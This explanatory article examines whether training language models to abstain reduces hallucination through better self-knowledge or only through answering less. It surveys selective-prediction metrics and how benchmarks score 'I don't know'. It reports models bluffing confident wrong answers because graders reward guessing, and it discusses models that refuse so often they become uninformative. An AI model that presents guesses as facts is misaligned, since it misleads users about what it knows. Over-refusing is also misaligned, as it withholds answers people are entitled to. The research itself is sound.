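# Whether rewarding abstention reduces hallucination by improving self-knowledge or by answering less

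## What is the claim that models hallucinate because guessing is rewarded?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they answer factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is right. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. A model can instead abstain by giving no specific answer, for example by replying "I don't know". When developers reward abstention during training, false answers become rarer. It is harder to explain why, and explanations usually start with the claim that models hallucinate because guessing is rewarded.

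Developers build a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model does little except continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-word training on a small set of curated dialogues, and commonly continues with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. In the human-feedback version, the reward usually comes from a second model that imitates human raters' preferences.

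*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) argued that models hallucinate because "training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in January, June and July, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

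This argument, the incentive diagnosis, explains both where false answers come from and why so many remain after later training.

### Why pretraining produces false answers

Models repeat falsehoods from their training text. To exclude that cause, Kalai and colleagues assume the text contains no errors, and they still derive a minimum rate of false output.

They do so by comparing generation with an easier task. Take all plausible statements and split them into a valid set $V$ and an error set $E$. Now make a quiz in which half the items come from the (error-free) training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and ask of each item whether it is valid. Any language model can take this quiz: count an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Write $\text{err}$ for the share of the model's output that is false and $\text{err}_{iiv}$ for its failure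 rate on the "is it valid?" quiz. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The factor of two arises because an error that the model wrongly rates above the threshold has a weight of only $1/(2|E|)$ in the quiz, while the model generates it with probability at least $1/|E|$. The other quiz failures are valid statements that the model rates below the threshold. In that case, the model assigns some probability to low-rated statements, most of which are false.

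The two subtracted terms are usually small. There are many more ways to get a birthday wrong than right, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The term $\delta$ measures a weak kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives its above-threshold statements and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining drives $\delta$ toward zero because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

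Spelling follows patterns, so a good model passes that part of the quiz. Birthdays follow none. For arbitrary facts of this sort the authors prove a more concrete bound: with probability at least 99%, a model trained on $N$ examples satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The facts seen once matter because of an old statistical estimate of Alan Turing's, in which the share of one-offs in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed altogether. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples the second and third terms take only about one percentage point off that. Country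 capitals appear over and over, so the bound is uninformative about them, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version that left out questions and abstentions.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because it applies to calibrated base models. A program that used a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The theorem would not apply to it because it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the paper, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

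### Why right-or-wrong grading favors the guess

The second half of the argument is that most tests of language models reward guessing, as exams do. A student who doesn't know an answer may still get it right by guessing, but gets nothing for leaving the question blank. Most language model tests likewise award one point for a right answer and zero for anything else.

Kalai and colleagues state as their Observation 1 that, under such a grader, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Some answer earns the point, so the probabilities that each possible answer is right must add up to at least one. Because the list of possible answers is finite, at least one has a probability above zero. Giving that answer therefore has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of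 being right, so its expected score is higher than a blank's. So a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

The authors call the proof trivial. Its importance depends on how common this kind of grading is, so they examined ten benchmarks (standard tests) from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric may still favor bluffing, because an abstention could score 3 or 4 as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

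Benchmarks do not train models, though, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language post that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. On accuracy alone, for example, OpenAI's older o4-mini looks slightly better than the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini.

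Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave this link some experimental support in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. They tested a simple remedy on four leading models, in which the model generates two answers to each question, checks whether they agree, and abstains if they do not. On 4,326 short factual questions, the remedy lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers instead deducted a point for each wrong answer, the remedy raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

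Training rewards may also encourage guessing, and more directly than benchmarks do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that the reward model learns this preference. If so, reinforcement learning rewards bluffing. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with an estimate of how much hallucination it accounts for. Observation 1 identifies the best response to a grader, but it does not show that real training finds that response, or that a model would abstain sensibly if the grading changed.

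### The confidence threshold

The proposed cure is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ for some number $t$ between 0 and 1. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero exactly when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The $pt$ terms cancel, leaving $p > t$. So $t$ is the confidence threshold, and answering is better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $t$ and worse when it is below.

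| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The September 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at $t = 0.75$ as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The *Nature* version corrects it to 3. The row for 0.5 matters most because training experiments commonly use a ternary reward (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer). Under that reward, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

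The idea is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a modern statement of Chow's rule, in which a wrong classification carries a penalty of 1, a refusal carries a penalty of $c$, and the system should refuse whenever its most probable class has a probability of $1-c$ or less. When $c = 1-t$, this is the same as answering only when confidence exceeds $t$. Kalai and colleagues credit Chow and present their own addition as the proposal to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can in principle adjust to it.

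Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, and this condition carries over to language models. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of the rule under estimation errors, found that it stops being optimal once the estimates are off. The algebra above can be used to decide whether a model should answer once $p$ is known, but it doesn't provide $p$.

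### The rival diagnosis

Perhaps, then, models hallucinate because they lack self-knowledge, the ability to tell which of their answers would be right, whether or not they act on that ability. *Position* (2026), an essay on memory in AI, takes a blunt version of this view and attributes hallucination to a lack of metacognition, the ability to tell what one knows from what one does not.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing what they don't know. They conjecture that improving this recognition is inherently hard. In their view, good calibration doesn't solve the problem. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which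 answers to withhold.

To refuse well, a model needs to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In their simulation, a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71 must discard 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

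Those figures come from simulated data. A model that refused questions at random would lose 80% of its right answers to get the same cut in errors, so a signal of 0.71, though weak, is better than refusing at random.

There is some evidence that penalizing wrong answers can't teach a model to recognize all of its hallucinations. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), some hallucinations come from the same internal recall process as correct answers, so the model's internal state looks similar in both cases. If a model recalls a wrong fact the same way it recalls a right one, it has no internal difference to act on, whatever the penalty.

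OpenAI leans the other way in its post. It says that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, and that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. The first point is fair and covers the easy cases. The 60% example is a problem for the second, because calibration can take little computation precisely because it is such a weak requirement.

### What each diagnosis predicts

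The two accounts predict different results when training rewards abstention. If the incentive diagnosis is right, the model already has usable information about which of its answers are unreliable, but grading has rewarded it for guessing anyway. Rewarding abstention should then make it refuse mainly where it would have been wrong, even with no improvement in its self-knowledge. If the rival diagnosis is right, the same reward makes the model refuse more often without helping it choose which questions to refuse. It should then lose right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones, unless the training also teaches self-knowledge.

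Both outcomes can look like success because both can lower the error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly. A model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong has an error rate of 40%. If it learns to refuse 400 questions at random, about 240 wrong answers remain and the error rate drops to about 24%, but about 40% of the answers it still gives are wrong, as before.

The two-answer remedy in the *Nature* paper offers an early hint because it involved no new training. The two sets of scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell by about a third and its right answers by less than a tenth. Random refusal would have reduced both at about the same rate, so the simplest version of the rival diagnosis is hard to maintain for these models. These results don't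 settle what training does, because the remedy relied on generating a second answer and comparing it with the first, and a model that has to decide in a single reply may not have that information.

The accounts are also less opposed than they seem. Yona and colleagues make a point about incentives when they say that developers are often unwilling to accept fewer answers in exchange for reliability. They also cite growing evidence that post-training degrades a confidence signal that was well calibrated in the base model, and Vempala likewise notes that post-training reduces calibration. Bad incentives could therefore be a cause of poor self-knowledge, because if a model is never rewarded for telling its good answers from its bad ones, training creates no pressure to preserve or sharpen that ability. In that case, rewarding abstention might improve self-knowledge, which neither account predicts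 in its simple form.

The mixture may also vary from question to question. If a model gives different dates when asked repeatedly for the same birthday, as DeepSeek's did, its answers show uncertainty, and a better reward could be enough to teach it to abstain. That won't work if the model gives the same wrong date every time, as confidently as it gives correct ones, because it shows no uncertainty that the reward could train it to act on.

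## How can better-chosen refusals be told apart from fewer answers?

Random refusals and well-chosen ones both lower the error rate, so telling them apart requires counting both the right and the wrong answers a model gives up. Researchers have done this for decades with classifiers, programs that sort images or documents into categories. They call it selective prediction, and their measures apply to language models almost unchanged.

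### Coverage, risk and error rate

Suppose a model receives $N$ questions, answers $R$ of them rightly and $W$ wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Coverage $c$ is the share of questions it answers, risk $r$ is the share of those answers that are wrong, and the error rate $e$ is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly:

$$c = \frac{R+W}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{W}{R+W}, \qquad e = \frac{W}{N} = c \cdot r.$$

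Most of the confusion arises because the error rate is coverage (the share of questions answered) times risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), so it falls both when a model's answers become more reliable and when the model gives fewer of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined coverage and risk, which trade off against each other, and noted that a system can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting everything. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the error rate "generalized risk", the chance that a system both accepts a question and gets it wrong.

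### Four ways to lower the error rate

A hypothetical model answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 400 right. After some change, it abstains on 500 of the questions. Here are four things that might have happened, with invented numbers.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Risk | Right if it had to answer all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything (before) | 400 | 600 | 60% | 60% | 400 |
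| (a) Withholds 500 at random | 200 | 300 | 30% | 60% | 400 |
| (b) Withholds the 500 it was already least sure of | 350 | 150 | 15% | 30% | 400 |
| (c) Has a better confidence signal | 390 | 110 | 11% | 22% | 400 |
| (d) Has better answers | 390 | 110 | 11% | 22% | 470 |

Withholding answers at random halves the error rate across all questions, but the answers still given are as likely to be wrong as before. If the model uses its existing confidence to decide when to abstain, it withholds 50 right answers and 450 wrong ones. Neither its knowledge nor its self-knowledge has improved, because it is only acting on a signal it already had. With a better signal, it withholds 10 right answers and 490 wrong ones, which is an improvement in self-knowledge. In the last row, the model has learned more, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only about as well as its original confidence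 did.

"It just answers less" fairly describes both (a) and (b), but one is much more useful to a user than the other. Also, (b) fits the incentive diagnosis, while (a) fits a diagnosis of poor self-knowledge.

### The risk-coverage curve

A developer who has a confidence score for every answer can set a threshold and withhold the answers that fall below it. Each threshold gives one coverage and one risk, and plotting these pairs produces the risk-coverage curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew one for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The classifier's risk was about 29% when it labeled every picture and about 6% when it labeled only the half it was most confident about. If every wrong label had received a lower confidence score than every correct one, the risk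 would have reached zero at 71% coverage.

In the invented example, random withholding gives a flat line at 60%. The old confidence signal gives a curve that passes through 30% at half coverage, and a model that starts acting on this signal moves along that curve. A better signal lowers the curve to 22% at half coverage. The curve still ends at 60% on the right, because ranking questions by confidence makes no difference when the model answers all of them. Better answers also lower the right end, to 53%.

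The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) makes this point about the raw scores of neural networks, which may be poor probabilities but still rank answers well. If training made a model halve every confidence it states, its calibration would change but its curve would stay the same.

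Two numbers commonly summarize all this. The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average risk over all coverages,

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc,$$

and lower is better. It mixes accuracy with ordering, so a model can lower its AURC just by knowing more. It is also sensitive to a few confident mistakes, because one wrong answer is a large share of the total when the model gives only a handful. Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10, a simpler picture set, where AURC preferred the method with lower accuracy and worse ordering. The better method had made a few very confident errors, on pictures that were ambiguous or that the dataset itself had mislabeled.

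AUROC, the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one in confidence, measures ordering alone. For a model that only answers or refuses, one can treat every answer it gives as high confidence and every refusal as low, and count ties as half. The chance is then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{share of right answers kept} - \text{share of wrong answers kept}\right).$$

Random withholding has an AUROC of 0.5. The old signal keeps 350 of 400 right answers and 150 of 600 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. The better signal reaches 0.90. The model with better answers stays at 0.81 because AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are right before any are withheld.

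Traub and colleagues propose a measure that keeps the two influences apart. They plot the error rate instead of risk against coverage, and the area under that curve is

$$(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is accuracy when the model answers everything. The first term comes from imperfect ordering and the second from being wrong in the first place. For the old signal in the example the terms are about 0.045 and 0.18, so even perfect ordering would shrink the area by only a fifth. The choice of summary matters in practice. When the team compared 13 confidence signals on six datasets, switching from AURC to this area changed the top three on five of them.

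### Random withholding as the baseline

Withholding answers at random leaves a model's risk unchanged, apart from chance variation. If risk falls by more than that once the model abstains, random withholding doesn't explain the fall.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics with a ternary reward and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model got 88.5% of problems right and 11.4% wrong, and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, and abstained on 6.1%. If the model trained without a penalty had abstained on 6.1% of problems at random, it would have got about 83.1% right and 10.7% wrong.

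So the refusals weren't random, but the comparison doesn't show which of the other explanations holds. Better formatting explains about a quarter of the drop in wrong answers, because the grading counted badly formatted replies as wrong and these fell from 1.6% to 0.2% of problems.

Refusals can also become less selective as a model refuses more often. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty from 5 to 10, abstentions rose from 13% to 34% of problems, while wrong answers fell by 2.5 percentage points and right answers by 19. The added refusals removed about twice as many wrong answers as random refusals would have, but they also removed nearly eight right answers for every wrong one.

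A confidence signal can do worse than random. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested systems built on six language models with PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. A separate program scored confidence by checking each claim against the evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, risk (the share of given answers that were wrong) was 51.5% at full coverage, 54.2% at 90% and 56.0% at 80%, so the withheld answers were right more often than the ones the system kept. The other five systems also had higher risk at 90% and 80% coverage than at full coverage. They say that risk declines as coverage falls, which may be true at lower coverage, but in their results risk was higher at both 90% and 80%. GPT-4o-mini's error rate across all questions still fell from 51.5% to about 45% at 80% coverage, which would look like an improvement to anyone who saw only that number.

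One common score is the prediction rejection ratio. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) describes a version that is 1 for perfect ordering, 0 for random ordering and negative for a signal that orders answers worse than random. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) applies the same ratio to current language models. The ratio compares areas across all coverages, but a similar comparison can be made at half coverage in the example. Random withholding leaves 300 wrong answers there, and perfect ordering leaves 100, since the model has only 400 right answers to fill 500 places. The old signal leaves 150, closing three quarters of the gap, while the better signal closes 95% of it.

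### Matched coverage

A model that beats the random baseline may be using confidence it already had before training, or it may have gained new self-knowledge. Testing this requires comparing it with the original model, set to refuse when its confidence is low, while both answer the same share of questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that a model trained to abstain gives only a single point on the graph because its refusals are built in, while the original model with an adjustable threshold gives a whole curve. They therefore set the threshold so that the original model answers as many questions as the trained one, and compare the two risks. In the example, the original model has a risk of 30% at half coverage. If the trained model also has a risk of 30% there, a threshold would have achieved the same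 result. If its risk is 22%, either its confidence or its answers have improved. One can instead fix the risk at, say, 30% and compare how many questions each model can answer, an alternative that *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out.

This comparison is difficult because the old model's confidence can be measured in more than one way. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two signals on the same classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One was the highest score that the network gave to any label. The other was how much the result varied when the network was run repeatedly with random parts switched off. When the classifier answered 60% of the pictures, its error rate on those pictures was about 10% with the first signal and more than 20% with the second, even though it gave each picture the same label in both cases. A newly trained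 model that answered 60% of the pictures with a 15% error rate would look better or worse than the old one depending on which signal the old one used.

Language models offer at least as much choice of confidence signals. A developer can use the probability a model assigns to its own words, ask how sure it is, or generate several answers and check whether they agree. A claim that training improved self-knowledge is therefore only as strong as the best signal from the original model that it was tested against. If that signal requires ten generated answers, a trained model that matches it in a single reply is still a useful improvement because it needs less computation.

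### Forced answers

A better signal and better answers can produce exactly the same results, as in the last two rows of the table. The results differ only when the model has to answer every question. The model with the better signal then gets 400 right, as before, and the one with better answers gets 470.

Forcing a model to answer the questions it declined also shows directly how well it chose its refusals. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a system in which one role searches for documents and another either answers from them or abstains. When the researchers forced the system to answer the questions it had declined, it got 10.94% right, compared with 53.84% of those it had chosen to answer. It was therefore much better than chance at choosing what to decline, though about one in nine refusals withheld a correct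 answer. The system was judging whether the documents were sufficient, which may be easier than judging its own memory.

However, a forced answer may not be the best the model could do. Park and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily toward abstaining may never learn to answer from difficult evidence, and that the damage can persist after they turn abstention off. A low forced score could therefore mean that the model could never answer the questions, or that training made it worse at answering them. Comparing the score with the original model's answers to the same questions helps distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues build on that comparison to split a difference in risk exactly into a part due to better answering and a part due to better withholding.

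### What one published pair of figures can establish

Developers often report only accuracy and an error rate, both as shares of all questions. If every reply counts as right, wrong or an abstention, the two add up to coverage, and the error rate divided by coverage is the risk. For example, 39% accuracy and an 11% error rate mean 50% coverage and 22% risk. The error rate alone doesn't determine coverage or risk, since an 11% error rate means 22% risk at 50% coverage but 55% risk at 20% coverage.

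Accuracy and error rate together cannot show how well a model chooses its refusals. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Across all questions, the first has a much lower error rate (0.05% against 8%) and the second has a much higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). But the second model might also reach 99% if it kept only the 5% of answers it was most sure of, and the two rates don't rule that out.

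The same pair of figures for the earlier model allows a comparison with random withholding. A lower risk means that training improved something and did not only add refusals. An unchanged risk does not prove that the model withheld answers at random, because training could have made its answers less accurate while improving its choice of which to withhold. Suppose the example model now knew only 250 of the 1,000 answers, and kept 200 of those along with 300 of its 750 wrong ones. Its figures would match those of random withholding, even though it chose its refusals fairly well.

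If a model that abstains gets more questions right than its predecessor did when answering everything, its answers must have improved, provided both models took the same test under the same conditions. This is because abstaining can remove right answers but never add any. A model's answers can also improve while it gets fewer questions right. In row (d), accuracy falls from 40% to 39%, although the model could now answer 70 more questions correctly.

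## How do benchmark scores value an answer of "I don't know"?

Leaderboards usually rank models by a single number, which cannot separate coverage from risk. Zhang and colleagues point out that any single score over all questions gives an abstention some value relative to a right answer and a wrong one. Benchmark designers set that value even if they never think about abstention.

### The price of an abstention

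Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $v$. If a model gets $R$ questions right and $W$ wrong and abstains on the other $A$, its average score over all $N$ questions is

$$\frac{R + vA}{N}.$$

With $v=0$, the score is accuracy, $R/N$, and an abstention counts the same as an error. With $v=1$, it equals $1 - W/N$, so ranking models by their error rate counts every abstention as a success. With $v=\tfrac12$, it equals $\tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{R-W}{N}\right)$, which gives the same ranking as accuracy minus error rate, and an abstention is worth exactly midway between a right answer and a wrong one.

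An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so $v$ is also the confidence threshold for answering. The threshold is 0 for accuracy, 50% for accuracy minus error rate, and 100% for the error rate. Under the error rate, an answer is worth giving only if the model is certain.

Accuracy on attempted questions, $R/(R+W)$, ignores abstentions. Its break-even point is the model's accuracy so far, since one more answer raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is higher than that. A model that is right on 90% of its answers would lower its expected score by giving an answer it is 85% sure of, and the surest way for it to score high is to answer very few questions.

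Two hypothetical models illustrate how much the scoring of abstentions matters. On 1,000 questions, a bold model gets 550 right and 400 wrong and abstains on 50. A cautious model gets 250 right and 50 wrong and abstains on 700.

| Score | Bold model | Cautious model | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 25% | Bold |
| Error rate (lower is better) | 40% | 5% | Cautious |
| Accuracy minus error rate | 15 | 20 | Cautious |
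| Accuracy minus half the error rate | 35 | 22.5 | Bold |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 58% | 83% | Cautious |

The bold model gives 650 more answers than the cautious one, 300 of them right and 350 wrong, so about 46% of the extra answers are right. On scores with a fixed threshold, the bold model comes first if the threshold is below about 46%, and the cautious model comes first if it is above. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person asking.

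### TruthfulQA and the useless truthful model

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early benchmark, reported two scores instead of assigning a single value to "I don't know". Its 817 questions span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and some people get them wrong because of a popular misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers tested a first batch of questions on that model and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them.

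TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" is therefore perfectly truthful but useless, so the benchmark also scores whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. For the question "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the answer "You smash a mirror" gets full marks for truth and none for informativeness. "I have no comment" gets full marks for truth and 0.1 out of 1 for informativeness, or 1 if nobody could have known the answer.

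The best model in 2021 was the largest GPT-3 with a "helpful" prompt. It was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, while a human participant was at 94% and 87%. The smallest version of another model, UnifiedQA, was nearly 3,000 times smaller than GPT-3 and also truthful on 58%, but it was both truthful and informative on only 8%.

The helpful prompt, an early experiment in encouraging abstention, instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain of the answer, and warned against common myths. Compared with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, it raised the share of GPT-3's answers that were truthful from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. About nine tenths of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from replies that gave the user little or no information.

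Even so, GPT-3 was not simply refusing at random. Informative answers fell from 98% to 63% of all its answers, but the share of informative answers that were true rose from about 19% to 34%. Random refusals would have left that share unchanged. Some of the improvement may have come from the warning about myths changing the answers themselves.

These figures are now out of date. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the benchmarks that modern models have saturated, meaning that scores are too high to tell the leading models apart.

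### SimpleQA's three grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. Each question has a single answer that two human trainers reached independently, and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got it wrong. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

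To get one number from three grades, the benchmark uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions:

$$F = \frac{2R}{2R + 2W + A}.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by answering only a few questions, but the formula still rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with the point, note that guessing always raises the expected score if the model is more than 50% confident. The exact threshold is lower. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it instead of abstaining adds an average of $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the expected score rises whenever $p > F/2$, where $F$ is the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being correct, and the threshold is lower still for weaker models.

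The bold model has an F-score of 56% and the cautious one 38%, so F-score ranks them in the same order as accuracy. Haas and colleagues found the same effect in real models on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions that uses the same F-score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted (56% and 54%), but Claude's F-score was half of Gemini's because Claude attempted only about a third of the questions.

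To avoid this loophole, Wei and colleagues suggested deducting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, a model would score above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers were right. None of the models they tested reached that level.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted this idea with a penalty of 1. Their benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and models answer without searching the web. The grader uses four categories, because a reply can also be partially correct. With $P$ for the number of partial answers, the main score is

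$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{R-W}{R+P+W+A}.$$

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. The benchmark also reports accuracy, $R/(R+P+W+A)$, and a separate measure:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{P+W+A}.$$

A partial answer has the same effect as an abstention in all three formulas. It earns no points in the index, doesn't count toward accuracy, and stays in the denominator of the hallucination rate.

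Here, "hallucination rate" means wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right, though some papers use the term for the error rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions. Multiplying the hallucination rate by one minus accuracy gives the error rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so its error rate was about 22% (26% of the remaining 84%). It gave more wrong answers than right ones, although Jackson and colleagues place it among the more reliable models.

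The hallucination rate can change even when the number of wrong answers doesn't, because its denominator counts only the questions a model didn't get right. The cautious model above gave 50 wrong answers out of 750 such questions, a rate of 6.7%. If it also withheld its 250 right answers, the rate would drop to 5%. If it learned the answers to 500 of the questions it now declines and still gave the same 50 wrong answers, the rate would triple to 20%. The measure shows how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right answer, but a change in it may reflect a change in knowledge.

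Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the index. A model that refused every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 they tested, though even the model that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5, which would move the break-even confidence from one half to one third. The same change puts the bold model ahead of the cautious one in the table above.

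Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an overall Intelligence Index, which values "I don't know" differently again. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the index gives 10% of the total to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate. If the non-hallucination rate is one minus the hallucination rate defined above, the cautious model would earn 7.2 of those 15 points, the bold one 6.1, and a model that refused every question 5.

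### Can one penalty suit every use?

The argument for a moderate penalty for wrong answers is that it discourages a model both from guessing blindly and from withholding answers it knows. Kalai and colleagues mention exams that have used such penalties, including India's JEE entrance exam, the American AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the SAT.

The penalty for a wrong answer is hard to choose because the harm varies with the use. A wrong suggestion does little harm to someone trying to remember the name of a film, but it could lead a nurse checking a dose to do serious harm. A model tuned to a penalty of 1 would guess too often for the nurse and abstain too often for the film fan. Wei and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, and consider it impractical to match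 the penalty to real harms.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The confidence threshold for answering can then be arbitrary or even random, and the test is still fair because every model is given the rules. They argue that if the penalty is hidden, no model can score best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model could in principle score best under all of them by answering more often when the penalty is low and less often when it is high. In the *Nature* version, they call such tests "open rubric" evaluations. They recommend adding stated penalties to existing benchmarks because leaderboards seldom include specialized hallucination tests.

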